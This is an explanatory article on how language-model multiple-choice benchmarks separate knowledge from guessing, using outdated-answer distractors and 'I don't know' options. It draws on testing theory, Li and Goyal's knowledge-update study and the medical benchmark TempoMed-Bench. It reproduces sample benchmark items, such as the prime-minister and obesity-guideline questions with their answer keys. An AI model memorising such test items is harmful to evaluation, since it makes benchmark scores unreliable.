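# Multiple-choice questions with an "unknown" option and an outdated answer: separating knowledge from guessing in language models

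## What does a multiple-choice score measure?

A multiple-choice question asks the test-taker to pick one answer from a short list. The format goes back to the Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914 (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, 2025), and it spread because marking it is cheap and takes no judgement. For the same reason, it is now a standard way to test large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models learn from very large collections of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Researchers compare them on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions, and usually report accuracy, the share of questions on which a model picked the correct option.

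A model can pick the right option without knowing the answer, and it can pick a wrong one for different reasons. Accuracy doesn't distinguish these cases. Some recent benchmarks try to separate them by adding two options to each question: an answer that used to be correct and "I don't know".

### The parts of a question

Suppose a multiple-choice question is "Who was prime minister of the United Kingdom on 1 August 2026?" and the options are Keir Starmer, Andy Burnham, Wes Streeting and Ed Miliband. The stem is the text of the question without its options. The correct option is Burnham, who took over from Starmer on 20 July. He was the country's seventh leader in ten years, according to ABC7 New York's *Andy Burnham becomes UK's next prime minister after meeting with King Charles* (2026). When the stem is about the latest date, as it is here, the correct option is also the current answer.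 The other three are distractors, wrong options that should look plausible to someone who does not know the answer. Starmer is an outdated answer because he was the correct one until 20 July. Streeting and Miliband are never-correct distractors because they never held the office. A fifth option, "I don't know", would be an "unknown" option, and choosing it would be abstention.

At least five different states can lead a model to choose the same option. It may know the current answer. It may believe an outdated one, where "believe" means only that training left the model firmly favouring that answer. It may have partial knowledge, enough to rule out some options but not to settle on one. For example, Starmer announced on 22 June that he would step down once his party had a successor (Xinhua, *Andy Burnham officially becomes British prime minister*, 2026), so a model whose training text ended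 that month might rule him out as prime minister in August but still have three names left. It may guess blindly, with every option equally likely. Or it may follow a surface cue in the options. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, found that always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia gave scores up to 9.0% above random guessing.

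A pick of "Burnham" fits four of these states. Accuracy counts all four as one correct answer.

### From accuracy to knowledge

The classical way to take the luck out of a score allows only two states, knowing and blind guessing. Let *k* be the share of items whose answer the model knows, and *m* the number of options per item. The model gets every known item right. On the remaining share, 1 − *k*, it guesses, and one guess in *m* succeeds. Its expected accuracy *a* is therefore

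*a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)/*m*

Subtracting 1/*m* from both sides gives *a* − 1/*m* = *k*(1 − 1/*m*), and so

*k* = (*a* − 1/*m*)/(1 − 1/*m*)

If a model scores 55% on four-option questions, the share of answers it knew is *k* = (0.55 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.40. On a 100-question test, that means it knew 40 answers, guessed the other 60, and got 15 of those guesses right.

Teachers used the same calculation long before language models existed. Frary's *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)* (1988) gives it as *R* − *W*/(*C* − 1), with *R* right answers, *W* wrong answers and *C* choices per item. For the case above, that is 55 − 45/3 = 40. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding audiovisual art, still applies the formula to each question under the name "chance-adjusted accuracy", because its questions have different numbers of options. There it measures only how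 much better a model does than random choice, and reading *k* as the share of answers the model *knows* is a much stronger claim.

The formula also holds only on average. Sixty blind guesses among four options give an average of 15 correct answers, with a standard deviation of about 3.4. Even if all the formula's assumptions were true, luck would typically shift the estimate of *k* by about 4.5 percentage points.

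### Why the two-state model fails

Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called the assumption that people either know or guess at random "usually totally implausible". In Frary's example of partial knowledge, someone who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items, but can rule out one wrong option on each, will on average guess 5 right and 10 wrong. The formula gives this person 5 − 10/3, or 1⅔ points of apparent knowledge, rather than the zero expected from random guessing.

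False beliefs, by contrast, lower the score. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) showed that misinformation always leads to lower expected item scores than complete ignorance. A model guessing blindly among four options would pick Burnham, the correct answer, a quarter of the time, while a model that firmly believes Starmer is still in office would never pick him.

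Both effects fit in one equation. Replace 1/*m* by *g*, the chance that the model lands on the current answer when it does not know it. Then *a* = *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*, and one observed number has to fix two unknowns. Three imaginary models, each taking 100 four-option items, show how much room that leaves:

| Items known | What happens on the other items | Lucky hits | Accuracy | *k* by the formula |
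|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | picks the outdated answer every time (*g* = 0) | 0 | 55% | 40% |
| 40 | guesses blindly among four options (*g* = 1/4) | 15 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | rules out two options and guesses between the rest (*g* = 1/2) | 45 | 55% | 40% |

The true share of known items ranges from 10% to 55% across the three cases, and accuracy doesn't distinguish them. The distribution of wrong answers might, because blind guessing would spread the second model's 45 errors about evenly over the three distractors, while all of the first model's errors fall on the outdated answer.

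*Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how unequal wrong options are in practice, using 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks. It builds on a statistical model from educational testing in which each option has a baseline attractiveness, *c*, and a slope, *a*, for how that attractiveness changes with the test-taker's ability θ (this *a* is not the accuracy above). The chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(*a*θ + *c*). In one example, a science question whose correct answer is "the Sun", the distractor "Saturn" attracts language models with partial knowledge, and its pull rises and falls with ability, unlike that of the other distractors.

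Fei and colleagues found that which wrong option a model chooses is strongly related to its ability, which would not be the case if every wrong answer were a blind guess. Recording the wrong option chosen, and not just that the answer was wrong, roughly doubled the statistical information per item about the model's ability (an average gain of 101%). When they estimated each model's ability from its wrong answers alone, the ranking correlated at 0.943 with the ranking from all the data. They used the probabilities that models gave to each option before any written reasoning, so the finding strictly applies only to answers given without such reasoning. They also fitted a separate term for models' preferences for certain positions in the list, such as option A. Because of such preferences, even a model with no relevant knowledge may not choose all options equally often.

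This matters little for ranking. Frary points out that when nobody leaves an item blank and all items have the same number of options, the corrected score is a linear function of the number right, so the order of the test-takers stays the same. It becomes a problem when someone reads the corrected score as an amount of knowledge. Researchers who test people have tried to measure partial knowledge directly, for instance by having students cross out options until they are unsure or by subtracting points for wrong answers, but *A comparative study of measures of partial knowledge in multiple-choice tests* (1997) found no method uniformly better than the others.

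### How a language model gives its answer

Researchers have to decide what counts as a language model's answer to a multiple-choice question, because the model doesn't tick a box as a person would. They commonly use one of two procedures.

One procedure for determining a model's choice compares probabilities. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The researcher shows the model the question and the lettered options, ends the text with "Answer:", and takes the letter with the highest probability as the choice. This always yields an answer, but the model can't reason in writing first. The other procedure lets the model write and then finds the chosen letter in its text, using either fixed search patterns, such as "The answer is" followed by a letter, or a second language model trained to extract answers.

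The procedures can disagree about which option a model chose. In *Right Answer, Wrong Score*, Molfese, Moroni and colleagues (2025) had people read 1,000 replies from eight small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) and mark which option each reply intended. They then measured how well each automatic method matched the readers, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. With a prompt that prescribed the answer format, comparing probabilities scored 94.1 and search patterns 97.9. With free-form replies, the scores fell to 74.7 and 90.7. The choice of method also changed the measured accuracy. When the models reasoned in writing before answering, search patterns gave an average accuracy of 57.6% on one benchmark, and an extraction model gave 60.3% on the same replies.

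An older variant of the probability method scored each option separately, without showing the model the others. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, estimated that 31% of the questions in ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, can hardly be answered that way. For example, a model that sees only the option "puppy" can't tell whether it is the right answer to "Which of these most likely has the greatest mass?" Showing all the options together raised the accuracy of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on that set from 64% to 93%, although the model's knowledge was the same.

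Some replies contain no usable answer. Molfese and colleagues list five reasons: the reasoning supports one option but the last line names another; the letter and the wording belong to different options; the model refuses; the reply is unrelated to the question; or the text hits its length limit before an answer appears. Refusals should be examined separately, because a model may refuse for lack of knowledge, which amounts to abstaining. Invalid replies can change a score considerably. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, tested 14 models on TempoMed-Bench, a set of 721 questions built from revised medical guidelines. They classed 8.89% of the replies from OpenAI's GPT-5 as invalid, and none of those from several smaller models. GPT-5's accuracy was 70.69% of all replies. Leaving out the invalid ones would raise it to 77.6%,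 an increase larger than many of the gaps between models on a leaderboard.

### The knowledge cutoff

Whether a model could know an answer depends on its knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data holds little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives a cutoff of January 2026 for Claude Opus 4.8, and Anthropic lists June 2026 for its current models, a few weeks before Burnham took office. If such a model answers "Starmer" for 1 August without access to a search engine, the news was missing from its training data, so the error does not show a failure to learn from that data.

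A model's training cutoff is imprecise, and developers may publish two dates for it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic gives February 2025 for reliable general knowledge and July 2025 for all the training data. Models' own statements about their cutoffs are unreliable. *LLMLagBench* (2025) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 gave its cutoff as April 2024, while Anthropic gave January 2025. Tests of what the model could answer showed breaks at February 2023 and December 2024. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) reports that knowledge can also extend a few months past the stated date. It treats the model's release date as the only firm upper limit, provided nobody adds newer facts to the system prompt.

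Not every model shows a clear drop, either. *FinCutBench* (2026), which tests financial knowledge month by month, found a stable boundary in some models, a decline without a well-defined date in others, and no decline over the period it covered in a third group. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on medical guidelines was lower for newer guidelines, falling in roughly a straight line by year, with no sudden drop at the cutoff. They suggest that recent guidelines appear less often in training text because other authors have had less time to cite them. If that is right, a model may not have learned a change even if it happened before the cutoff, since the outdated answer may well be more common in the training data than its replacement.

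### Construct validity

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) define construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score gives evidence for claims about what the benchmark is meant to measure. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the articles presenting these benchmarks, 53.4% gave evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The team also warns that when a benchmark requires a particular answer format, a low score may reflect trouble with the format, and advises testing the ability to follow it separately.

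Accuracy on the prime-minister question is evidence that a model can recognise the right name among four. People usually want to make the stronger claim that the model knows who holds the office and would say so unprompted. Balepur and colleagues treat checking an answer and producing one as separate skills, and cite research in which language models are inconsistent between the two. Frary makes the same point about people, who often recognise an answer they could not have produced. He adds that no theory predicts how large this effect will be for a given test, with or without a correction for guessing, so anyone who wants to infer what a test-taker can do from a multiple-choice score has to find the relation by experiment.

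## How much do the wrong answers on offer change the score?

If the wrong answers in the prime-minister question were three footballers, almost any model would pick Burnham without knowing more about British politics. Exam writers have studied this effect for decades. An experiment that tested the same language models twice on the same 1,000 facts, with one of the wrong answers replaced the second time, shows how large the effect can be.

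### Wrong answers that almost nobody picks

*Functional Distractors* (Haladyna and Downing, 1988) discusses plausible wrong answers that are "negatively discriminating", meaning that people who choose them tend to do worse on the test as a whole. Testing researchers usually also treat a distractor as non-functional if fewer than 5% of test-takers choose it. Many exam questions contain such options. *How Many Options is Enough for a Multiple-Choice Test Item?* (Haladyna and Downing, 1993) examined three testing programmes, concluded that questions seldom have more than three useful options, and suggested writing two or three options instead of the customary four or five.

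The 5% rule is too strict for easy questions. Raymond, Stevens and Bucak (2018), in *The optimal number of options for multiple-choice questions on high-stakes tests*, give the example of a five-option question that 82% of test-takers answer correctly. If the rest spread evenly over the four distractors, each distractor gets 4.5%, and the rule classes all four as non-functional although they work equally well. Gierl and colleagues had already noted the problem in a 2017 literature review. Raymond's team replaced the fixed 5% with a threshold of 0.1 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of test-takers who answer correctly, so a distractor counts as functional if it gets at least a tenth of the wrong answers. On 840 five-option questions from a licensing exam for physicians, the fixed rule classed 58.9% of the distractors as non-functional, and the new one classed 34.7%. The team acknowledges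 that any such threshold is arbitrary.

They also estimated how much a rarely chosen distractor affects the score. They deleted the least popular distractor from every question and randomly reassigned the people who had chosen it to the four remaining options. The average score rose from 74.3% to 74.6%, because an average of 1.3% of test-takers had chosen the deleted option and a quarter of them were reassigned to the correct answer. Deleting a distractor at random, which sometimes removed a popular one, raised the average to 75.9%. These figures come from a calculation rather than a second exam. They are least reliable for popular distractors, because real test-takers who lost their favourite wrong answer would not choose at random among the rest.

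### Wrong answers taken from real mistakes

Sadler (1998), in *Psychometric Models of Student Conceptions in Science*, analysed a 47-question astronomy test with many popular distractors (wrong options). Each question offered the scientific answer and four mistaken ideas, which the test's makers had collected from interviews with students, open-ended tests and earlier research. This method is now called distractor-driven testing. 1,250 American students in grades 8 to 12 took the test at the start and end of a science course.

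One question asked for the main reason why summer is hotter than winter. Only 12% of the students chose the correct answer, that the sun is higher in the sky, although blind guessing among the five options would give 20%. Another 45% chose the earth's changing distance from the sun, and 36% chose the changing distance between the sun and the northern hemisphere. These choices are more useful to a teacher than the low score, which alone would suggest ignorance, because they show that 81% of the students preferred an explanation based on distance.

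Learning something can also lower a person's score on such questions. Sadler fitted a statistical model of the same family that Fei and colleagues later applied to language models, with an added hidden category for students who are guessing. On the question of what causes night and day, the estimated chance of a correct answer was 63% for weak students, 46% for middling ones and close to 100% for the best. Many of the middling students chose the earth's movement around the sun instead. The chance of a correct answer showed a similar dip on 45 of the 47 questions. Sadler compared students of different ability and did not follow individuals as they learned, so the results don't prove that each student passes through the mistake. But they show that a higher score on one such question doesn't always mean more knowledge.

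Herrmann-Abell and DeBoer later used the method in *Using distractor-driven standards-based multiple-choice assessments and Rasch modeling*, giving 91 chemistry questions to 13,360 students. *Validity and Reliability of Scores Obtained on Multiple-Choice Questions* describes a simple way to find good distractors by first asking the question without options and collecting the wrong answers. In that study, replacing non-functional distractors with such answers reduced the gap between the questions' expected and observed difficulty from about 0.4–0.6 standard deviations to 0.15.

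However, Sadler cites a 1987 study by Narode, who found that mathematics questions with the most common wrong answers as distractors were harder and separated strong students from weak ones less well. Narode suspected that publishers of standardised tests leave such questions out for this reason. A test that ranks people well may therefore be poor at showing what they believe.

Balepur and colleagues point out that developers of language-model benchmarks rarely use educators' guidelines for writing distractors. Under these guidelines, distractors should be truly wrong, free of giveaways and not too easy to rule out. Distractors can also be too plausible. Balepur's team cites a study of common-sense questions in which people rated a distractor as the most plausible option more than 20% of the time.

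An outdated answer is probably a language model's nearest equivalent to a student's misconception. The answer may appear many times in the training data, in texts that were correct when they were written.

### The same facts with and without the old answer

In *Memorization vs. Reasoning*, Li and Goyal (2025) directly tested how much offering an outdated answer changes the score. Their Knowledge Update Playground is a set of 1,000 news updates for studying how well a model learns new facts from further training. The updates are invented, so no model could have read them beforehand.

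OpenAI's GPT-4o generated most of the material. It first listed facts that could plausibly change about people, companies, landmarks and other well-known things, then invented a chain of events that would overturn each fact. For example, the Edinburgh International Science Festival has private sponsors, and in the invented update it gives them all up. About 90% of the updates change the whole statement in this way, and the rest only swap a name, a number or a place.

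Li and Goyal then filtered the pairs of old and new facts using two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.3. They gave the models each fact as a separate true-or-false question and kept a pair only if the models called the old fact true and the new one false. This removed roughly 30% of the pairs. From the rest, they kept one pair for each person, company or other subject.

GPT-4o then wrote five news articles about every update. Li and Goyal mixed these with real news about the same subjects, about 48 articles each, and compared three ways of training on the collection:

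- Plain training uses the articles as they are.
- Rephrasing adds copies of the invented articles in other styles, such as Reddit posts or podcast transcripts.
- Memory-conditioned training, their own method, puts a passage in front of each article that the model itself wrote earlier about the same subject. The model thus reads the news next to what it already "remembers".

The multiple-choice test has two forms. In both, the question is "Which of the following about [the subject] is True?" and there are four options. One form offers the new fact and three distractors that were never correct. The other replaces one of those distractors with the old fact, which serves as the outdated answer. The table shows the percentage of the time each model picked the new fact, with the percentage for the old fact in brackets. The three trained versions wrote down what they recalled about the subject before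 answering.

| Model's access to the news | Llama, old fact not offered | Llama, old fact offered | Mistral, old fact not offered | Mistral, old fact offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 14.2 | 1.0 (93.0) | 16.1 | 2.9 (90.7) |
| Plain training | 41.5 | 17.3 (67.2) | 34.5 | 4.2 (88.3) |
| Rephrasing | 41.1 | 19.7 (66.1) | 58.9 | 40.4 (41.4) |
| Memory-conditioned training | 60.7 | 45.1 (45.4) | 71.0 | 34.5 (57.8) |
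| Relevant passages supplied with the question | 93.0 | 82.2 (15.9) | 93.0 | 74.5 (20.8) |

Replacing one wrong answer lowered every score in the table. Mistral's best result fell from 71.0% to 34.5%. Even with passages retrieved from the articles, the models chose the outdated answer on 16% to 21% of the questions.

### Scores below chance

When the old fact was not among the options, the untrained models scored 14.2% and 16.1%, well below the 25% expected from blind guessing. On 1,000 questions, blind guessing would give about 250 correct answers, with a standard deviation of 14. Llama got 142, so it must have been biased against the new fact.

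The classical correction for guessing fails here because it gives *k* = (0.142 − 0.25)/0.75 = −0.14, and the share of answers known cannot be negative.

Even a score near 25% doesn't establish blind guessing. The untrained Mistral model, reasoning in writing before it answered, scored 26.4% when the options left out the old fact. When the old fact was included under otherwise identical conditions, the model picked it 91.8% of the time. The model strongly favored the old fact, but the first version of the test didn't offer it.

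Li and Goyal attribute the low scores to their distractors, which they deliberately made very misleading. They told GPT-4o to make each distractor longer than the correct answer and to include more names, numbers or places. The untrained models may have chosen these options as much for their detail as for their content. But where GPT-4o followed the instruction and the old fact was absent, the correct answer was the shortest option, so a program that always chose the shortest option would get every question right without any knowledge. The untrained models evidently didn't follow that rule.

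The filter is the other reason for the low scores, and it partly determined the untrained models' results in advance. Li and Goyal had already removed every new fact that the models accepted and every old fact that they rejected, so the models were likely to prefer the old facts. The stem also gives no date, and the old facts were true in the real world, so an untrained model that chose one was giving a reasonable answer. The 93.0% therefore can't serve as an estimate of how often language models prefer outdated information in general.

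It isn't wholly circular, though. The filter covered the old and new facts but not the distractors, so the models might have rejected the distractors as well. And on 7.0% of the questions that offered the old fact, Llama did not choose a statement it had called true when the statement was presented alone. So the format of a question can change a model's answer even when the content stays the same.

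The untrained scores are most useful as a baseline. Llama with no knowledge of the update scores about 14% in one version of the test and 1% in the other, rather than 25%. When the trained and untrained models both reason before answering, memory-conditioned training raises Llama's score by 38.8 points without the old fact as an option and by 41.8 points with it. These gains are similar, although the final scores are 15.6 points apart.

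These results also complicate the rule about functional distractors. When the old fact was on offer, the two never-correct distractors together received only 6.0% of the untrained Llama model's answers, about 3% each, so the 5% rule would class them as non-functional. In the version without the old fact, three distractors written to the same instructions received 85.8% of its answers. (The rule normally counts people answering one question, while these figures count questions answered by one model, but the same reasoning applies.) Whether a distractor is functional therefore depends on the other options, and one that is rarely chosen alongside an outdated answer may become the most common choice when that answer is removed.

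### A ranking that reverses

The drop in scores matters because, on Mistral, it differed enough between methods to change which one scored higher. Memory-conditioned training beat rephrasing by 71.0% to 58.9% when the old fact was not among the options, but lost by 34.5% to 40.4% when it was. On 1,000 questions, rephrasing's 5.9-point lead is about 2.7 standard errors if one treats the two sets of answers as independent, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain it. Differences between training runs could still contribute, since Li and Goyal give only one figure for each method. On Llama, their own method, memory-conditioned training, scored higher both times.

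The reversal comes from the questions on which Mistral chose the outdated answer. It picked the old fact on 57.8% of the questions after memory-conditioned training, compared with 41.4% after rephrasing. Among the remaining answers, memory-conditioned training is ahead again, with 82% correct against 69% for rephrasing. This comparison is rough because the remaining questions are not the same for both methods. Still, it suggests that memory-conditioned training made Mistral better than rephrasing did at recognising the news, but less likely to choose it over the old fact.

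The wrong answers on offer affect how much reasoning seems to help, as well as the ranking. Mistral after plain training scored 17.4% when it answered at once and 34.5% when it first wrote down what it recalled, so reasoning seems to double the score. When the old fact was one of the options, it scored 4.3% and 4.2%, so reasoning made almost no difference.

Training had not erased the old facts. When Li and Goyal told the trained models that the date was December 2023 and asked again whether the old statements were true, the models answered yes more than 97% of the time. This is right for a model that should know both what was true and what is true now, but it means the two facts compete whenever a question doesn't make the date clear.

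The reversal didn't appear on free-form questions. Li and Goyal wrote roughly 4,200 of these on the causes, effects and details of the updates, and memory-conditioned training beat rephrasing on both models. On details such as names and numbers, Mistral scored 64.3% with memory-conditioned training and 47.0% with rephrasing. But these questions stated the update before asking about it, so the old fact was unlikely to interfere. They resemble the multiple-choice version without the old fact, where memory-conditioned training also came out ahead.

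Both rankings are valid, but they measure different things. A test without the outdated answer measures whether a model can pick out the new fact from other unfamiliar claims, while adding the outdated answer also tests whether the model chooses the new fact over the one it learned earlier. People who ask a chatbot about a changed rule or a new office-holder need it to do the latter, so a benchmark whose wrong options were never correct can overstate how well a model has kept up. These effect sizes come from two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and Li and Goyal warn that larger models may behave differently.

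### Passing the test and still using the old fact

A correct choice on these questions was also weak evidence that the model would use the new fact elsewhere. Li and Goyal wrote 60 more questions by hand, all about updates for which both models had answered the multiple-choice questions correctly. Each new question asks for a list in which a model is likely to mention the subject of the update, but doesn't name that subject. One asks which events Baillie Gifford, an investment firm, still sponsors. A model that has learned the news about the Edinburgh festival should leave the festival out, but in the example that Li and Goyal print, the model listed it first.

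The models failed almost completely even after Li and Goyal had given them extra training on the 4,200 free-form questions and answers. Depending on the model and method, 78% to 85% of replies relied on the old fact and 0.3% to 3.0% on the new one. The rest fitted neither, but some of these may be good answers, because a reply that leaves out the festival avoids the mistake without mentioning the update. The share that relied on the old fact is therefore the safer figure to use.

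Searching the articles helped less than it had on the multiple-choice questions. When models answered using passages found by search, 66.2% of replies relied on the old fact. One likely reason is that the multiple-choice options repeat the articles' wording, which makes the right passage easy to find, while a question about Baillie Gifford doesn't contain the festival's name. Even when Li and Goyal supplied the correct passages, 25.5% of replies relied on the old fact.

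The percentages show that a model can be much better at recognising a new fact than at using it unprompted. They don't predict how often models make this mistake in ordinary use, because Li and Goyal wrote only sixty questions and designed them to provoke it.

The models' written reasoning also supports this. Li and Goyal read 100 of the passages the models wrote before correct multiple-choice answers. A quarter only copied or reworded the options. In those that added something, 58% of the concrete details came from the articles, and the models made up the rest.

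### Can text statistics predict which wrong answer a model will pick?

It would help to know how attractive a distractor is before testing models on it. One possible measure is how often each option appears in large text collections, where outdated answers may well appear more often than their replacements.

Zotos and colleagues found that always choosing the most prevalent option beats guessing. They measured prevalence by comparing meanings instead of counting words. For each question, they combined all the options, without the stem, and retrieved the five Wikipedia passages closest in meaning. They then assigned each passage to the option it resembled most. An option with three of the five passages has a prevalence of 0.6.

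The gain from always choosing the most prevalent option varied widely, even among questions written by people. It was 9.0 percentage points on a set of general science questions, 2.4 on a university immunology course, and 0.9 on three-option questions in biological psychology. It also depended on who wrote the wrong answers. Zotos's team kept the stems and correct answers of the science questions and had several language models write new wrong answers. The most prevalent option was correct 34.0% of the time with the original wrong answers, 39.0% with those from Alibaba's Qwen3-80B, and 19.4% with those from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. The score of this strategy, which uses no knowledge of science, therefore differed by almost 20 points between the two models' wrong answers.

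For people, prevalence was a poor guide to what is attractive or difficult. In the university courses, the prevalence of the correct answer (again without the stem) barely correlated with how many students got the question right, with coefficients between −0.05 and 0.03. The team also asked 106 people which option in each set most members of the public would recognise, and if anything they leaned towards less prevalent terms. This may be because people don't write down what everyone takes for granted. For example, "green banana" is far more common in Google's collection of digitised books than "yellow banana".

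Zotos and colleagues did not have any language models answer the questions, so we still don't know whether prevalence predicts the models' choices. Li and Goyal tried a different statistic, perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to a model. After training, the invented articles had much lower perplexity than the old facts (about 4.7 versus 12 for Llama after plain training), yet the model kept choosing the old facts. The comparison is not quite fair, since a long article gives a model more context for predicting the next word than a single sentence. But the articles' perplexity was also nearly the same for questions the model got right and those it got wrong, so it couldn't have predicted the errors.

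The correct answer's advantage also depended on the text collection. It appeared in Wikipedia and in textbooks, but not consistently in a broader mixture that included news articles and forum threads. When an outdated answer is on offer, the choice of collection could determine whether Starmer or Burnham is the more prevalent answer, because Wikipedia's editors replace "Keir Starmer is prime minister" when it stops being true, while news archives keep every article that called him that.

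## How is a question with an outdated answer among its options written?

Li and Goyal invented their updates, so they knew exactly what had changed. Testing models on real changes requires finding the changes and a record of what was correct before. Guan and colleagues found both in clinical guidelines, in which medical societies advise doctors on diagnosing and treating a condition. Societies revise these guidelines every few years and date each version, and the old versions stay in the archives. Their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, which appeared in May 2026, consists of questions about what changed between versions.

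### From 23,195 papers to 721 questions

Guan's team started with PubMed Central, a free archive of more than 7.5 million biomedical papers, and kept every paper with "guideline" in its title or article-type label. This gave 23,195 candidates. The filter was deliberately loose, so it also kept papers that only discuss guidelines, such as a review of tuberculosis guidelines for children.

A language model then read each candidate. If a professional society had issued the paper as a guideline, the model listed all earlier guidelines on the same topic from the same organisation. It found at least one for 2,920 papers. Guideline writers don't always cite earlier versions, and a model can miss some, so the team also had a model check PubMed's list of similar articles for them. They dropped any chain of successive versions whose newest guideline was an older version in another chain, which left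 3,411 chains. Many contain only one earlier version, and most span less than ten years.

To compare versions, the team needed the full text of every guideline in a chain, which they often didn't have. When they had it, a model compared the newest version with each older one and extracted pairs of recommendations that had changed. A second model scored every pair. This step produced 721 pairs, and a model wrote one question about each. The newer guidelines in these pairs date from 2008 to 2026 and the older ones from 2001 to 2025.

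Guan and colleagues attribute the small number to their strict criteria and the missing full texts. They don't state what score a pair needed, and they don't mention physicians checking the finished questions when they describe the construction. The 721 questions may also not all be independent. Guan and colleagues instructed the extracting model to find as many changes as possible, so one thorough revision could supply several questions.

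### Same disease, same patients, same decision

A new recommendation replaces an old one only if both answer the same medical question. The scoring model therefore had to check that the two named the same disease, patient group, stage or severity, and decision, such as which treatment to try first. Guan's team told it to go by the wording alone and not to fill gaps with medical reasoning, even where that reasoning would be sound.

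Their example is diverticulitis, an inflammation of small pouches in the bowel wall. Suppose the old guideline gives advice on complicated diverticulitis, and the new one on patients with a pelvic abscess after drainage. Such an abscess can be a complication of diverticulitis, but the pair still fails because a question has to describe one patient. If that patient has a drained abscess, nobody can be sure what the writers of the old guideline would have advised, so the supposedly outdated answer might never have been correct for this patient.

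A pair could score 1, 0.5 or 0. It scored 1 only if both recommendations were specific and the new one clearly replaced or modified the old one. Modest changes scored 0.5. For example, if a treatment "may be preferred" under the old guideline and the new one drops the preference, doctors can continue as before. Pairs about different patients or decisions scored 0, as did pairs too vague to compare.

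Medicine often advances by dividing a disease into subtypes that need different treatments. This strict rule excludes such a change unless the old guideline had already named the subtypes, so TempoMed-Bench best covers cases where the doctor's question stayed the same and the answer changed.

### The stem and the five options

The team based its question-writing prompt on the item-writing guide of the US National Board of Medical Examiners, NBME (2021), which develops exams for medical students and physicians. In this style, the stem describes a patient (age, complaint, history, examination, test results) and ends with a focused question, such as what to do next. The options should all be of one kind, such as treatments, and similar in length and grammar. Someone who knows the subject should usually be able to answer without seeing the options.

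The prompt also ruled out a none-of-the-above option. NBME objects to this option because it forces test-takers to weigh the listed answers against every possible answer that isn't listed, which is unfair when the correct answer is only the best of those listed.

Guan and colleagues also required the stem to name the organisation and the year of its guideline, without using the words "current" or "prior". The patient's details could not reveal the change unless the recommendation depended on them. The model then wrote the new recommendation as option A, the old one as option B, and two plausible alternatives that matched neither as options C and D. The team added "I do not know" as a fifth option and made versions with the options in a different order for testing.

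Options C and D are meant to be distractors that were never correct, but the prompt compares them with only two versions of the guideline. In a chain of three or more versions, a distractor could match one that the question doesn't mention. A careful question writer would check the distractors against the whole chain.

The exam rules also don't fit this purpose perfectly. NBME wants questions to test how well people apply their knowledge, not whether they recall an isolated fact, but a question about what one society recommended in a particular year partly tests recall. A competent doctor might treat the patient correctly today without remembering what year the advice changed.

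### A question about obesity

One question describes a 45-year-old Korean woman who has gained 6 kg in three years. She is 160 cm tall and weighs 62 kg, so her body mass index (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) is 62/1.6² = 24.2. Her waist measures 87 cm. She has high blood pressure, a fatty liver and blood sugar in the diabetic range, and she asks whether she meets the criteria for obesity. The model must choose the most appropriate diagnostic approach under the 2024 guideline of the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity.

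Under the society's 2022 guideline, an adult is obese at a BMI of 25 or more, so this woman is not. The 2024 guideline no longer relies on BMI alone. Doctors should also confirm excess body fat, either by measuring it directly or by taking another body measurement, such as waist circumference. They then look for "clinical obesity", which means excess fat with organ dysfunction, metabolic abnormalities or functional impairments, regardless of BMI.

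| Option (shortened) | Role when the stem names 2024 | Under the 2022 guideline | Under the 2024 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Confirm excess fat from the large waist, and diagnose clinical obesity because of the diabetes and fatty liver | Current answer | Wrong | Correct |
| B. Don't diagnose obesity, because BMI is below 25; deal with the other conditions separately | Outdated answer | Correct | Wrong |
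| C. Diagnose obesity from the waist alone, ignoring BMI and the other conditions | Never-correct distractor | Wrong | Wrong |
| D. Scan for body fat, but put off any diagnosis until BMI reaches 25 | Never-correct distractor | Wrong | Wrong |
| E. I do not know | "Unknown" option | Abstention | Abstention |

To ask about the older guideline, Guan's team changed 2024 to 2022 in the stem and nothing else, which makes B the correct option instead of A. Without a year, the question would have no single correct answer, because a researcher interpreting a medical record from 2023 needs B and a doctor seeing the patient today needs A. The stem also has to name the society, because other societies may use different criteria.

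The answer for 2024 is less certain than it appears in the table. The guideline calls for confirming excess fat "in addition to BMI". This could mean that BMI must also be high, in which case a woman with a BMI of 24.2 does not qualify and B is still correct.

The new criteria resemble a definition that an international commission published in *The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology*. According to *Implications of a New Obesity Definition Among the All of Us Cohort*, a person can meet that definition in any of three ways:

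- a high BMI together with at least one other high body measurement, or a BMI above 40 on its own;
- at least two high body measurements, regardless of BMI;
- excess body fat on a scan.

The woman's waist is large, and it is 54% of her height, above the usual limit of 50%. She would therefore probably qualify through two high measurements, but option A uses only her waist.

Researchers have applied the commission's definition to East Asian patients in both ways. *Age- and sex-specific associations of underweight and excess adiposity with incident CKD*, a Korean study of people with diabetes, counted women with a waist of 85 cm or more as having excess fat even if their BMI was below 25, which would include the woman in the question. *The impact of the Lancet Commission definition of obesity on its prevalence* required a BMI of at least 25 and, in women, a waist of at least 80 cm, which would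 exclude her on those two measures. So a model that chooses B for 2024 may be repeating the 2022 rule or applying a strict reading of the new one.

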